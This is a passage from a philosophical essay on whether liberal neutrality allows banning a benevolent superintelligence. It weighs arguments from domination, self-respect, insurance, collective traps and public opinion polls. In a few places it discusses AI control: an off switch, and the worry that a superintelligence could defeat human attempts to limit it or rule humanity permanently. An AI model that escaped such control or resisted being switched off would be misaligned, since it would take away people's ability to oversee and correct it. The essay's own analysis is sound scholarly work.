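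Consent would not remove the domination either. Mill thought that nobody could use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, and a slave who has signed a contract is as much in his master's power as any other. If a majority voted to let the machine govern, the minority and everyone born later would live under a power they had not chosen. Resignation does even less to remove the domination. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he saw no alternative and was more afraid that everyone would die. People in his position have not consented, and even consent would protect them only if they could later withdraw it.

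A right to switch the machine off is therefore the most promising remedy. If citizens could do so whenever they wanted, the machine would be in the same position as the friend with the key to the drinks cupboard. But besides the legal right, they would need control of the machine's power supply and enough practising doctors and engineers to manage without it. They would hardly be free to turn it off if doing so would close the hospitals.

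Sparrow doubts that such control is possible, because writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it. A benevolent machine would presumably leave the switch alone, but Sparrow thinks people would still depend on what it happened to want. He says this would be true even if the machine were certain never to turn against them, because it would still have the power to do so.

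By that standard hardly anyone is free now. Most armies could easily overthrow their country's parliament, and the main reason they do not is that soldiers do not want to. Republicans can answer that a general who plans a coup needs thousands of people to join him, and any of them might refuse or report him. A single superintelligence would need nobody's help, so its goodwill would be a weaker safeguard than an army's loyalty, even if the goodwill never failed.

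The argument from domination therefore supports prohibiting a superintelligence that people cannot overrule, even one that treats them well, unless its benefits are great enough to justify the loss of freedom. It gives no reason to ban one that people could really dismiss. If engineers can find a way to keep a superintelligence under human control, the argument supports a delay until they do, followed by strict rules about who exercises that control. If they can never find one, it supports a permanent ban.

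### Whether self-rule belongs to justice

Ben could defend collective self-rule in two ways. He could say, as some followers of Aristotle do, that taking part in politics is one of the best things a human being can do. Rawls called this view civic humanism and rejected it as a basis for law because it is a conception of the good, which citizens may not share. Anna, for example, may prefer an afternoon with her sister to a council meeting. Or Ben could say that citizens must take part in politics to protect their rights, and Rawls accepted this claim. But it is weakest when the machine is benevolent, which is the case a good-life ban addresses. Such a machine would not rob or injure anyone, so most of those rights would be safe without citizens' efforts.

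Ben therefore needs Pettit's claim that being in another's power is bad in itself, however the power is used. To keep this neutral, he must present it as a claim about people's status and not about how they should spend their time. A liberal might object that status is a relation between citizens, and a machine that ruled everybody alike would not place Anna below Ben. But an absolute king's subjects could also be equal to one another, and they were still not free. Rawls counted the right to vote and hold office among the basic liberties that justice requires, so on this reading self-rule is a matter of justice. Anna could insist on having that right even if she never meant to use it, just as people who never go to court want the right to a fair trial.

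The neutral reading protects less than Ben may want. It requires only that citizens be able to overrule the machine, which they still can if they listen to its advice and freely follow it nearly every time. If Ben objects that such citizens are lazy and live diminished lives, he is arguing from civic humanism again.

### Self-respect and the two moral powers

Another starting point is Rawls's claim that citizens have two "moral powers". One is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. The other is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. He thought everyone had an interest in developing and using these powers, whatever else they believed, so a government can protect these powers without favouring any one conception of the good. He also thought self-respect was perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs.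 People who think their plans are worthless, or doubt that they can carry them out, may lose the will to pursue anything.

Ben could argue that a superintelligence would damage all of these. A girl who asked it what to believe and whom to marry might never learn to form a view of her own, and jurors who always followed its verdict would get no practice in judging fairly. Adults might struggle to respect themselves if nobody had any use for their skills. Ben could cite Rawls, who later wrote that governments should act as employer of last resort, because a lack of opportunities for meaningful work destroys citizens' self-respect.

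Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, reasons similarly from the moral powers, but about AI in today's workplaces. Critics say that software that assigns tasks and monitors staff deprives workers of autonomy, alienates them from their work and dominates them. Place thinks these complaints often assume a contested idea of how people should live. One courier who got his orders from an app told a researcher that the job was interesting because he saw new streets and met new people every day. If the state abolished the job to restore his autonomy, it would overrule his own view of his life.

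But Place takes the complaints seriously. If workers can find only jobs in which software controls every move, they cannot live by their own conception of the good for much of the day. If they never meet colleagues, they have fewer chances to compare their plans with other people's and reconsider their own. So people need a real choice of work, including the choice to give up some control for better pay. Place would secure that choice by regulating AI rather than banning it, through three measures: a social minimum (probably a basic income), a right to contest algorithms' decisions, and support for workers who want to own a business together.

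Like Osawa's plan to promote meaningful work, this solution assumes that employers still need workers. If a superintelligence made workers unnecessary, Ben could say that regulation had failed and that only a ban could protect self-respect.

The best reply is that self-respect does not depend on being needed by the whole economy. Rawls thought people mostly get it from equal rights and from smaller groups whose members value what they do. An amateur cellist does not despise herself because better recordings exist, as long as her quartet values her playing. Unemployment is humiliating today partly because other people have jobs, and it might humiliate nobody if almost everyone lived without one. Disease also damages the moral powers far more directly than a clever machine does. A man with advanced dementia can no longer revise his plans or follow an argument about fairness. A ban that kept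 the cure from him would leave him without these powers so that other people could exercise theirs more.

The argument from the moral powers therefore supports regulation, such as schools that teach children to make decisions without superintelligence, and perhaps a delay while governments set them up. It would support a ban only if people's judgment declined so far that they could no longer act as citizens, and no milder measure could prevent this.

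### What people would insure against

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Tom Parr (2022) asks what a government owes to people who lose their jobs to machines. To avoid assuming that work is good for them, he considers what insurance they would have bought. The idea comes from Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a community where wealth is fairly divided, everyone is under forty, and a disease strikes at random after that age. Each person could decide how much insurance to buy. A carefree man who bought none could not later complain that a cautious woman who paid high premiums was better protected.

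The market must be fair for this to work. Everyone has the same amount to spend, and insurers offer everyone the same policies on the same terms. Buyers know the average risk but not their own, which prevents a lorry driver from buying extra cover because he knows that driverless lorries are coming. Both sides know roughly what each policy costs and what it does. No real market meets these conditions, so the government has to estimate what people would have bought, for example by asking what the average buyer would choose, and then provide it through taxes and public services.

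Parr thinks most people would first insure their income, so the procedure would justify unemployment benefits. But nearly everyone also values work for other reasons, such as practising a skill, having colleagues or earning other people's approval. He therefore expects people to buy retraining and economic policies that create new jobs, and he thinks a basic income would probably be popular too. He doubts that many would pay for a tax to slow automation, because they would lose cheaper goods and more pleasant working conditions. He makes an exception for extreme cases where automation moves far faster than it does now.

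The procedure lets the state spend money on jobs without declaring that work is part of a good life. Richard Arneson objected that a right to meaningful work "arbitrarily privileges that good" over other goods that people may want just as much. Parr avoids this objection because his policies depend on how much people themselves would give up for work, and if they all preferred free time, they would buy something else.

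Superintelligence would be an extreme case, and it would make some of Parr's policies useless. Retraining an accountant as a programmer would do little good if the machine did both jobs better. An income would still be worth having, and the machine would make it easy to pay for. It remains an open question whether people would also buy a delay or a ban.

The premium would include the lives that the machine could have saved. If it could prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would expose the average person to an extra risk of death of about 1 in 270:

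31 million preventable deaths ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 0.37 per cent

American loggers, who have one of the country's most dangerous jobs, face a risk of dying at work of about 1 in 1,000 a year. A ten-year delay would carry a risk of death of about 1 in 27, and few people would accept that to keep their jobs for another decade. If the machine could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the risk would be about 1 in 1,300 a year, and some might accept it for a few years to prepare for the change. A permanent ban would impose the risk on every later generation too.

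Ben could object that buyers cannot know what life with a superintelligence would be like, so the condition about information fails. They might learn too late that they had undervalued being useful. That is a fair reason to distrust precise answers, but buyers could equally overestimate how much they would miss work. Parr says that his procedure sets only a minimum, and that self-respect might justify further protection. As it stands, the insurance argument supports generous benefits, policies that create jobs where jobs are still possible, and perhaps a short delay.

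### When people use what they would rather be without

People sometimes use a product only because others do, and would be better off if it didn't exist. This can happen when other people's use of the product makes life worse for anyone who stays away. A student may join Instagram to avoid being left out of the parties everyone arranges there, although she would be happier if nobody used it. Economists normally assume that people who choose a product are better off because it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether social media instead traps its users in this way.

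The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up a TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they explained that they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept. A student who would leave for $50 but asked for $80 might therefore miss an offer of $60.

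They then changed what other students would do. In one question, the researchers would also ask all the other participants at the same university to deactivate their accounts for money. In another, every participant would deactivate, including the student answering, and she could either pay for this to happen or ask for compensation. According to the earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. A later policy brief, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, gives these averages:

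| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| Users leave while others are also asked to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants leave: value to users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants leave: value to users and non-users together | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the average TikTok user was $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had used it, but would have been about $79 worse off as the only person to leave. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone had left. People who used a platform but wished it didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of people would have preferred a world without map apps, which were included for comparison.

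The results come from young adults considering a four-week deactivation, and the researchers warn that the findings may not hold for older people. Some students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. For Instagram, students put the chance at about 45 per cent on average. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt probably did not cause the effect.

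This applies to superintelligence only by analogy. No superintelligence has existed for people to try, so nobody has measured what they would pay to live without one. But a similar trap is easy to imagine. A lawyer might enjoy drafting her own arguments but consult the machine because her opponents do. Parents might want their son to struggle with his homework but give him the machine so that he does not fall behind his classmates. They would all choose to use it but might still wish that nobody had it. A law could then give them what they want but cannot get alone, without the state having to say that drafting or homework is good for anyone.

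The analogy is weakest for the machine's greatest benefits. Instagram is useful mainly because other people use it, but a cure for arthritis would help Anna even if she were the only patient to get it. In this respect a superintelligence would be more like a map app. A ban would also seriously harm people who were not in the trap. In the experiment, 40 per cent of TikTok users did not want to be rid of the platform, even though they would have lost only four weeks of videos. A lawyer's willingness to pay a few thousand dollars to be free of the machine does not show that Anna should lose the use of her hands.

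Bursztyn and colleagues do not think their results justify a broad ban on social media for adults, because many adults benefit from it. They prefer rules aimed at the features that make people afraid to leave, and perhaps warning labels or moderate taxes. They also suggest that groups could agree to limit their own use, and some of them have founded a company, Nomo, to help people spend time offline together. Similar measures would free people from many of the traps a superintelligence might create. For example, courts could require lawyers on both sides to draft some arguments unaided, and schools could require students to do some homework unaided. A collective trap could justify a temporary ban if nearly everyone wanted one, but a permanent ban would also bind later generations, who might want superintelligence.

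### Whether a view of the good comes back in

The experiment measures how much people would pay but not why, so its results can include views about how other people should live. A student who fears missing a party is affected personally. But suppose most students at a college would pay to close its mosque because they dislike having Muslims pray nearby. Few liberals would count that payment as a reason to close it, however large it was. Ben has both kinds of reason for wanting to live without the machine. If he has to use it to keep his job, a neutral state can count the pressure on him. If he minds that Anna gets her answers from a machine, he is objecting to how she lives, and that objection does not become neutral when a million people share it.

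The insurance argument has the same weakness. People might buy a ban because they fear losing their own income or skills, or because they want others to live by human effort. Ordinary insurance pays the policyholder without restricting what other people do. If officials counted only what buyers wanted for themselves, the procedure would stay neutral, but demand for a ban would be lower.

Ben's argument from self-respect relies on a conception of the good when he insists that people can respect themselves only by doing work that the rest of society needs. Many people, including contented pensioners, would deny this. Without that claim, Rawls's two moral powers give Ben a reason to want good schools and a basic income, and Anna a reason to want a cure for dementia.

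The argument from domination is the hardest of the four to dismiss as a disguised view of the good, because someone who cares nothing for politics can still object to having a master. But Ben would have to accept that his objection ends when people can reliably overrule the machine. If he still wanted a permanent ban after that, because people would follow the machine's advice too readily or no longer make their own discoveries, his reason would again be that they were living less well.

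## What people say they want, and what that can justify

If Ben's reason for a ban is ultimately a view of how people should live, he might add that most people share that view. Anna might answer that most people want cures. Both could cite surveys, since some show large majorities against superintelligence and others show surprisingly high trust in machines. But pollsters have hardly ever asked about a benevolent superintelligence, and even a large majority does not always justify a law.

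### Evidence that people would welcome it

The most favourable figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more than chatbots. The report also found that 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.

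People can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern them. For CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, researchers asked how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. A man who gets good help with a letter to his landlord may well report high trust, partly because the chatbot has no power over him. The 37 per cent were judging ability, and someone can think a machine would decide better and still want to decide for himself. Their answers also depend on their opinion of their politicians, which in some countries is very low.

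The participants may have been unusually fond of AI as well. Two-thirds said they used it for emotional support at least once a month. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), only 15 per cent of American adults had used AI for personal advice and 5 per cent for companionship. The questions and countries differ, but a gap this wide suggests that CIP's sample includes many heavy users.

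An older European survey comes closer to measuring a wish to be governed by machines. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven countries, and about a quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians guide decisions about running their country. But the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that 70 per cent also thought unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre responsible, linked the preference for AI to growing mistrust of politicians. Few respondents had any experience of an AI that could discuss policy, so most had to imagine the AI they were comparing with politicians.

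Americans have used AI more since then, but they still don't want it in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that people are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. In the March 2026 poll, 80 per cent said they would not be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

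In *Superintelligence survey*, Max Tegmark (2017) of the Future of Life Institute asked readers whether they wanted there to be "general intelligence far beyond human level", and 14,866 people had answered when he published the results. They had chosen to take a survey that accompanied his book on AI, so even a huge majority among them would be weak evidence of what the public wants.

Tegmark also asked people which of twelve futures from the book they preferred. In the "benevolent dictator" future, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people are glad of it. In the "protector god" future, an AI helps people so discreetly that they still feel in control. In a third, people give up advanced technology and live rather like the Amish. These descriptions would be worth putting to a representative sample, because they specify how the AI behaves and ask people only which life they would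 want.

### Evidence that people would resist it

American polls record much more resistance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, backed two of them: *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, and the institute's own *New Poll* (2026), which appeared with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Three more date from September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another by Bryson Gillette. Quinnipiac University Poll published the third, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

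| Poll | Who answered, and when | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | 64% want no "superhuman AI" until it is confirmed safe and controllable, or ever |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | 69% agree with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support; 9% disagree |
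| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

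The Future of Life Institute's 2025 questionnaire was fairer than the institute's aims might suggest. Respondents read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" from superhuman AI and that critics warned of "extreme risks". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) stresses that only 5 per cent wanted such AI as quickly as possible.

But the 64 per cent who resisted consist of two groups. About 34 per cent of respondents said they would allow superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 30 per cent said they would never allow it. Some of the second group may have answered "never" because they think no proof of safety could be good enough. So fewer than a third of people in a poll that campaigners cite in favour of prohibition wanted a permanent ban, whatever their reason.

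The questions in the February 2026 poll were more leading. The 69 per cent figure comes from asking people whether they agreed with a principle from the Declaration, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Another question offered a choice between two packages. In one, people stayed in charge, children were protected and companies were accountable for harm. In the other, AI developed quickly, governments avoided heavy rules and markets decided what worked. Eighty per cent chose the first, but neither package suited a voter who wanted both strict protection for children and a superintelligence.

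Changing the alternative offered in a poll can reverse its result. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who were asked about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Campaigners for and against a ban could both truthfully cite this poll.

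The autumn polls fit the second result better. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing down to stopping. Findings on age conflict. In the June poll, concern rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 or over, but Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The contradiction could be due to sampling, since the June poll used volunteers from online panels and AP-NORC used a panel recruited to represent the population, or to the different questions they asked.

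All these polls surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity, but a ban for the sake of the good life would have to be worldwide to work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that citizens generally put safety before innovation, which is again a view about danger.

### Danger and dislike

Most of the poll questions mix fear of superintelligence with dislike of the life people would have with it. When Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligent AI in 2026, 58 per cent opposed building it and 61 per cent expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Those figures add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of voters must have held both views, and as many as 58 per cent could have. This means that somewhere between about a third and all of the opponents expected humans to lose most or all control. Any others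 might have opposed building it for some other reason.

The 2025 poll has more detail about reasons, because people rated several of them separately. Sixty-six per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 65 per cent said the same of machines replacing human decision-making, and 61 per cent of changes to human society and values. The figures are probably close because many people who disliked the whole idea approved of every reason against it, not because people mind losing their way of life almost as much as dying. Nobody asked them to rank the reasons, or to say which would still matter if the AI were safe.

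Only 8 per cent of respondents thought that curing diseases was a bad reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but 22 per cent thought that ending "disease, aging, and death" was a bad reason to develop superhuman AI. Some of the 22 per cent may believe that a good life has to end. But the second question was also about a more powerful AI, so some may have thought that no benefit was worth the risk.

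The poll published with the Declaration came closest to covering the good life. Seventy-two per cent agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships "that give life meaning". But hardly anyone wants a machine to replace their family, and people can agree with the poll's statement without wanting a law against such replacement. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried that AI "can make people lazy" and lead to a lack of personal connections. Her fear resembles Ben's, but she added that the speed of AI's progress did not really bother her.

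### A survey that would separate them

No pollster appears to have asked people whether they would want superintelligence if it were safe. Quinnipiac came closest in March 2026, when it asked 1,397 adults whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Three per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent a human alone and 81 per cent both.

This might show that people value human judgment for its own sake, but most could have chosen both because a second reader might catch a mistake. Only the 14 per cent clearly preferred a less accurate reading. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed the result to a lack of trust in AI. If he is right, many respondents did not accept that the tool was more accurate. A better survey would check whether respondents believed what they were asked to assume.

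It could begin like this:

> Imagine that scientists have proved that a new AI is safe. It is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. It harms nobody, no company or government can seize it, and everyone can use it for free. It would cure most diseases, and everyone would have a comfortable income. It would also make nearly all new discoveries, and few people's work would be needed.

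The pollster would then ask four questions:

1. Would you use it yourself?
2. Would you rather live in a world with it or without it?
3. Should the law forbid everyone to build it?
4. If so, is your main reason that you do not believe it would be safe, that your own life would be worse, that other people would live worse lives, that people should govern themselves, or something else?

The first two questions need to be separate because, as the experiment with TikTok and Instagram showed, people may use something they would rather nobody had. The fourth question would identify people who rejected the assumption of safety. Pollsters should also tell one group that voters could switch the machine off at any time, and another that nobody could. If support for a ban were much lower in the first group, most of the opposition would be to domination rather than to an easy life. A third group could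 get the same description without the claim about safety, to measure how much of the opposition comes from fear.

Even this survey would record only what people think about a life nobody has lived, after considering it for a minute or two. But its questions would at least be about the machine that a ban for the sake of the good life is meant to forbid.

### Preferences about other people's lives

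Suppose 70 per cent of people said that the law should forbid even this machine. Whether that was a reason to pass the law would depend partly on why they wanted it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people have or do themselves, from external preferences, which are about what others have or do. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents want the pool because they like to swim. Others never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral.

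Dworkin argued that a government weighing people's preferences should leave out the external ones. If it counted them, theatregoers' chances of getting a theatre would depend on what their neighbours thought of them, so the government would not be treating them as equals. He also called this a kind of double counting, because swimmers would benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, because the swimmer and the admirer each have one preference and the town counts each once. Hart is right about the arithmetic, but it is still unfair for someone to lose a theatre because other people look down on it.

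In the polls on AI, the same answer can express either kind of preference. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks, which is a personal preference about his own life. His neighbour might want the trucks banned because she thinks young men need hard work. Both would tell a pollster that they opposed the trucks.

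Ben has preferences of both kinds, and they are hard to separate. He wants pupils who can hope to discover something, but partly because he thinks everyone ought to live in a society where people make the discoveries. Dworkin knew that the two kinds are often mixed in this way and that voters cannot be asked to separate them. His remedy was individual rights, which take certain decisions away from majorities when external preferences would probably settle them. But he thought some restrictions violate no right. A city may make a street one-way, for example, without wronging the drivers who liked it as it was.

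On this view, a majority's fear of a dangerous superintelligence is a good reason for a law, because wanting to stay alive and keep one's wages is a personal preference. If the superintelligence is benevolent, people have no reason to fear that it will kill them, and in the imagined survey everyone has an income. Some people would still want a ban for personal reasons, such as wanting to be useful. But a much larger share of the support would come from people who objected to how others would live, and Anna could fairly ask the government to disregard their objections.

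### Whether a majority may enforce its morality

The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that a majority's view of how others should live could sometimes justify a law. In 1957 a government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended that Parliament legalise sex between consenting men in private. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the criminal law to protect it, just as it uses laws against treason to protect the state. His argument did not depend on whether the morality was correct. To justify a ban, an ordinary juror had to feel something like disgust or indignation at the conduct, rather than mere disapproval. Devlin also wanted the law to tolerate whatever society could safely bear.

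If Devlin was right, Ben would only have to show that nearly everyone feels strongly that a life of human effort is better, and a survey might show that. He would not have to prove that it is better.

Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that there was no evidence that private sexual conduct made societies fall apart, and compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Devlin may have meant instead that a society consists of its shared morality, but then any change in people's moral views would end one society and begin another, which is an odd way to describe moral change. Parliament followed Wolfenden's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, and society did not disintegrate. Hart also warned against confusing democracy with what he called moral populism, the belief that a majority has a moral right to dictate how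 everyone lives.

The demand for evidence is easier to meet for superintelligence than for private sex. A machine that did most of the important work would visibly change schools, towns and governments, and neighbours who no longer needed one another might drift apart. But a survey cannot show that this would destroy a society, because it only records what people fear. If society would in fact break down, Ben would not need Devlin's argument. Even Mill could allow a law to prevent a breakdown, because it would harm people whatever they valued.

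Public feeling does not seem strong enough for Devlin's test either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Attention to AI may have grown during the alarming autumn that followed, but if most people who expected extinction ranked other issues higher, it is hard to believe that the public would be outraged by a machine that cured Anna's arthritis.

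Dworkin, who joined the dispute in 1966, agreed that a community's morality might matter, but argued that what most people say they feel is not necessarily a moral position. They might be expressing a prejudice, a personal aversion or a mistake about the facts, or repeating what others say. Someone who calls machine-made medicine degrading, but cannot explain why insulin or spectacles are not, has expressed an aversion. Legislators who wanted to act on public morality would have to ask for people's reasons and examine them. A survey that records only whether people agree does not provide those reasons.

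### Preferences that people have grown into

Even a sincere personal preference can be poor evidence of what is good for someone. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they cannot have something else. Amartya Sen found an example in an Indian health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally worse off than widowers but complained far less about their health, apparently because they had learned to expect very little.

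Ben could use this against a future survey in which people who had lived with a superintelligence for a century said they were happy to leave discovery and government to it. They might be like the widows, content because they had never known anything better. If so, their contentment would not refute the second premise of the case for a ban, that striving, achievement and self-rule are part of a good life whether or not a person wants them.

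But the same reasoning casts doubt on people's present attachment to effort. Nobody has ever been able to avoid ageing, and few have been able to avoid work, so people may have persuaded themselves that these things give life its meaning. Some of the 22 per cent who rejected ending disease, ageing and death as a reason to develop superhuman AI may have done so because they had learned not to want what they couldn't have.

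Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check whether people oppose a change merely because they are attached to the way things are. People who oppose a change in one direction should ask whether they would welcome a change in the other and, if not, why the present position is best. A survey could do something similar by asking half its respondents to imagine that the world had always had a benevolent superintelligence. They would then say whether the government should shut it down, knowing that human work would be needed again and dementia would return. If most people opposed both building the machine and shutting it down, they probably prefer whatever they are used to. That preference would still count for something, like the attachment of Wall's farmer to his farm, but as a reason to change slowly, whichever world they started from.

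Anna's wish for a cure is the opposite of an adaptive preference, since she has wanted healthy hands for twenty years with no prospect of getting them. Ben's wish is easier to doubt because he wants the only kind of society he has known, though that doesn't show he is wrong. A woman who has never left her home town may be right to love it, and the natural test is to let her see other places and watch whether she comes back. Mill's experiments of living would test Ben's preference in the same way.

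### A majority that wants the machine

The survey might instead find that 70 per cent of people want a benevolent superintelligence. Most of them would presumably want cures and free time for themselves, and the state could count these personal preferences in favour of allowing it. Others might want Ben to have the machine too, because they think he wastes his life marking homework. That external preference is no more a reason for the state to interfere with Ben than his dislike of Anna's leisure is a reason to interfere with her.

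If nearly everyone in such a society came to find it disgusting to refuse the machine's help, the majority could use Devlin's argument to try to close Ben's town and protect their shared morality. Ben could then appeal to Hart's objections.

Enthusiasm for AI can be adaptive too. In CIP's research, 44.5 per cent of people felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and only 4.8 per cent felt less certain. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with people may win their trust whether or not it deserves that trust. A benevolent superintelligence would not deceive anyone into supporting it, but voters will probably form their opinions of superintelligence while using commercial products made by companies that want them to come back. Those opinions would be better evidence if some of the voters had also spent a few months without AI.

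A majority also could not settle by itself whether a machine should govern. The 37 per cent who think AI could make better decisions than their representatives are free to ask it how to vote, or to let it run their own finances. But even if their share grew to 70 per cent, they could not consent to a permanent ruler on behalf of the other 30 per cent.

Majorities have much more authority over how to introduce a safe machine. Someone has to decide how quickly to phase it in, which offices to reserve for people and who may switch it off. Everyone must live with the same answer, and several answers would be fair to both Anna and Ben, so a vote is a reasonable way to choose. Polls already give some guidance. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. The wording encouraged agreement,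 but AP-NORC asked a different question and found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Anna could still have the cure if the machine had an off switch, so she can want one as much as Ben does.
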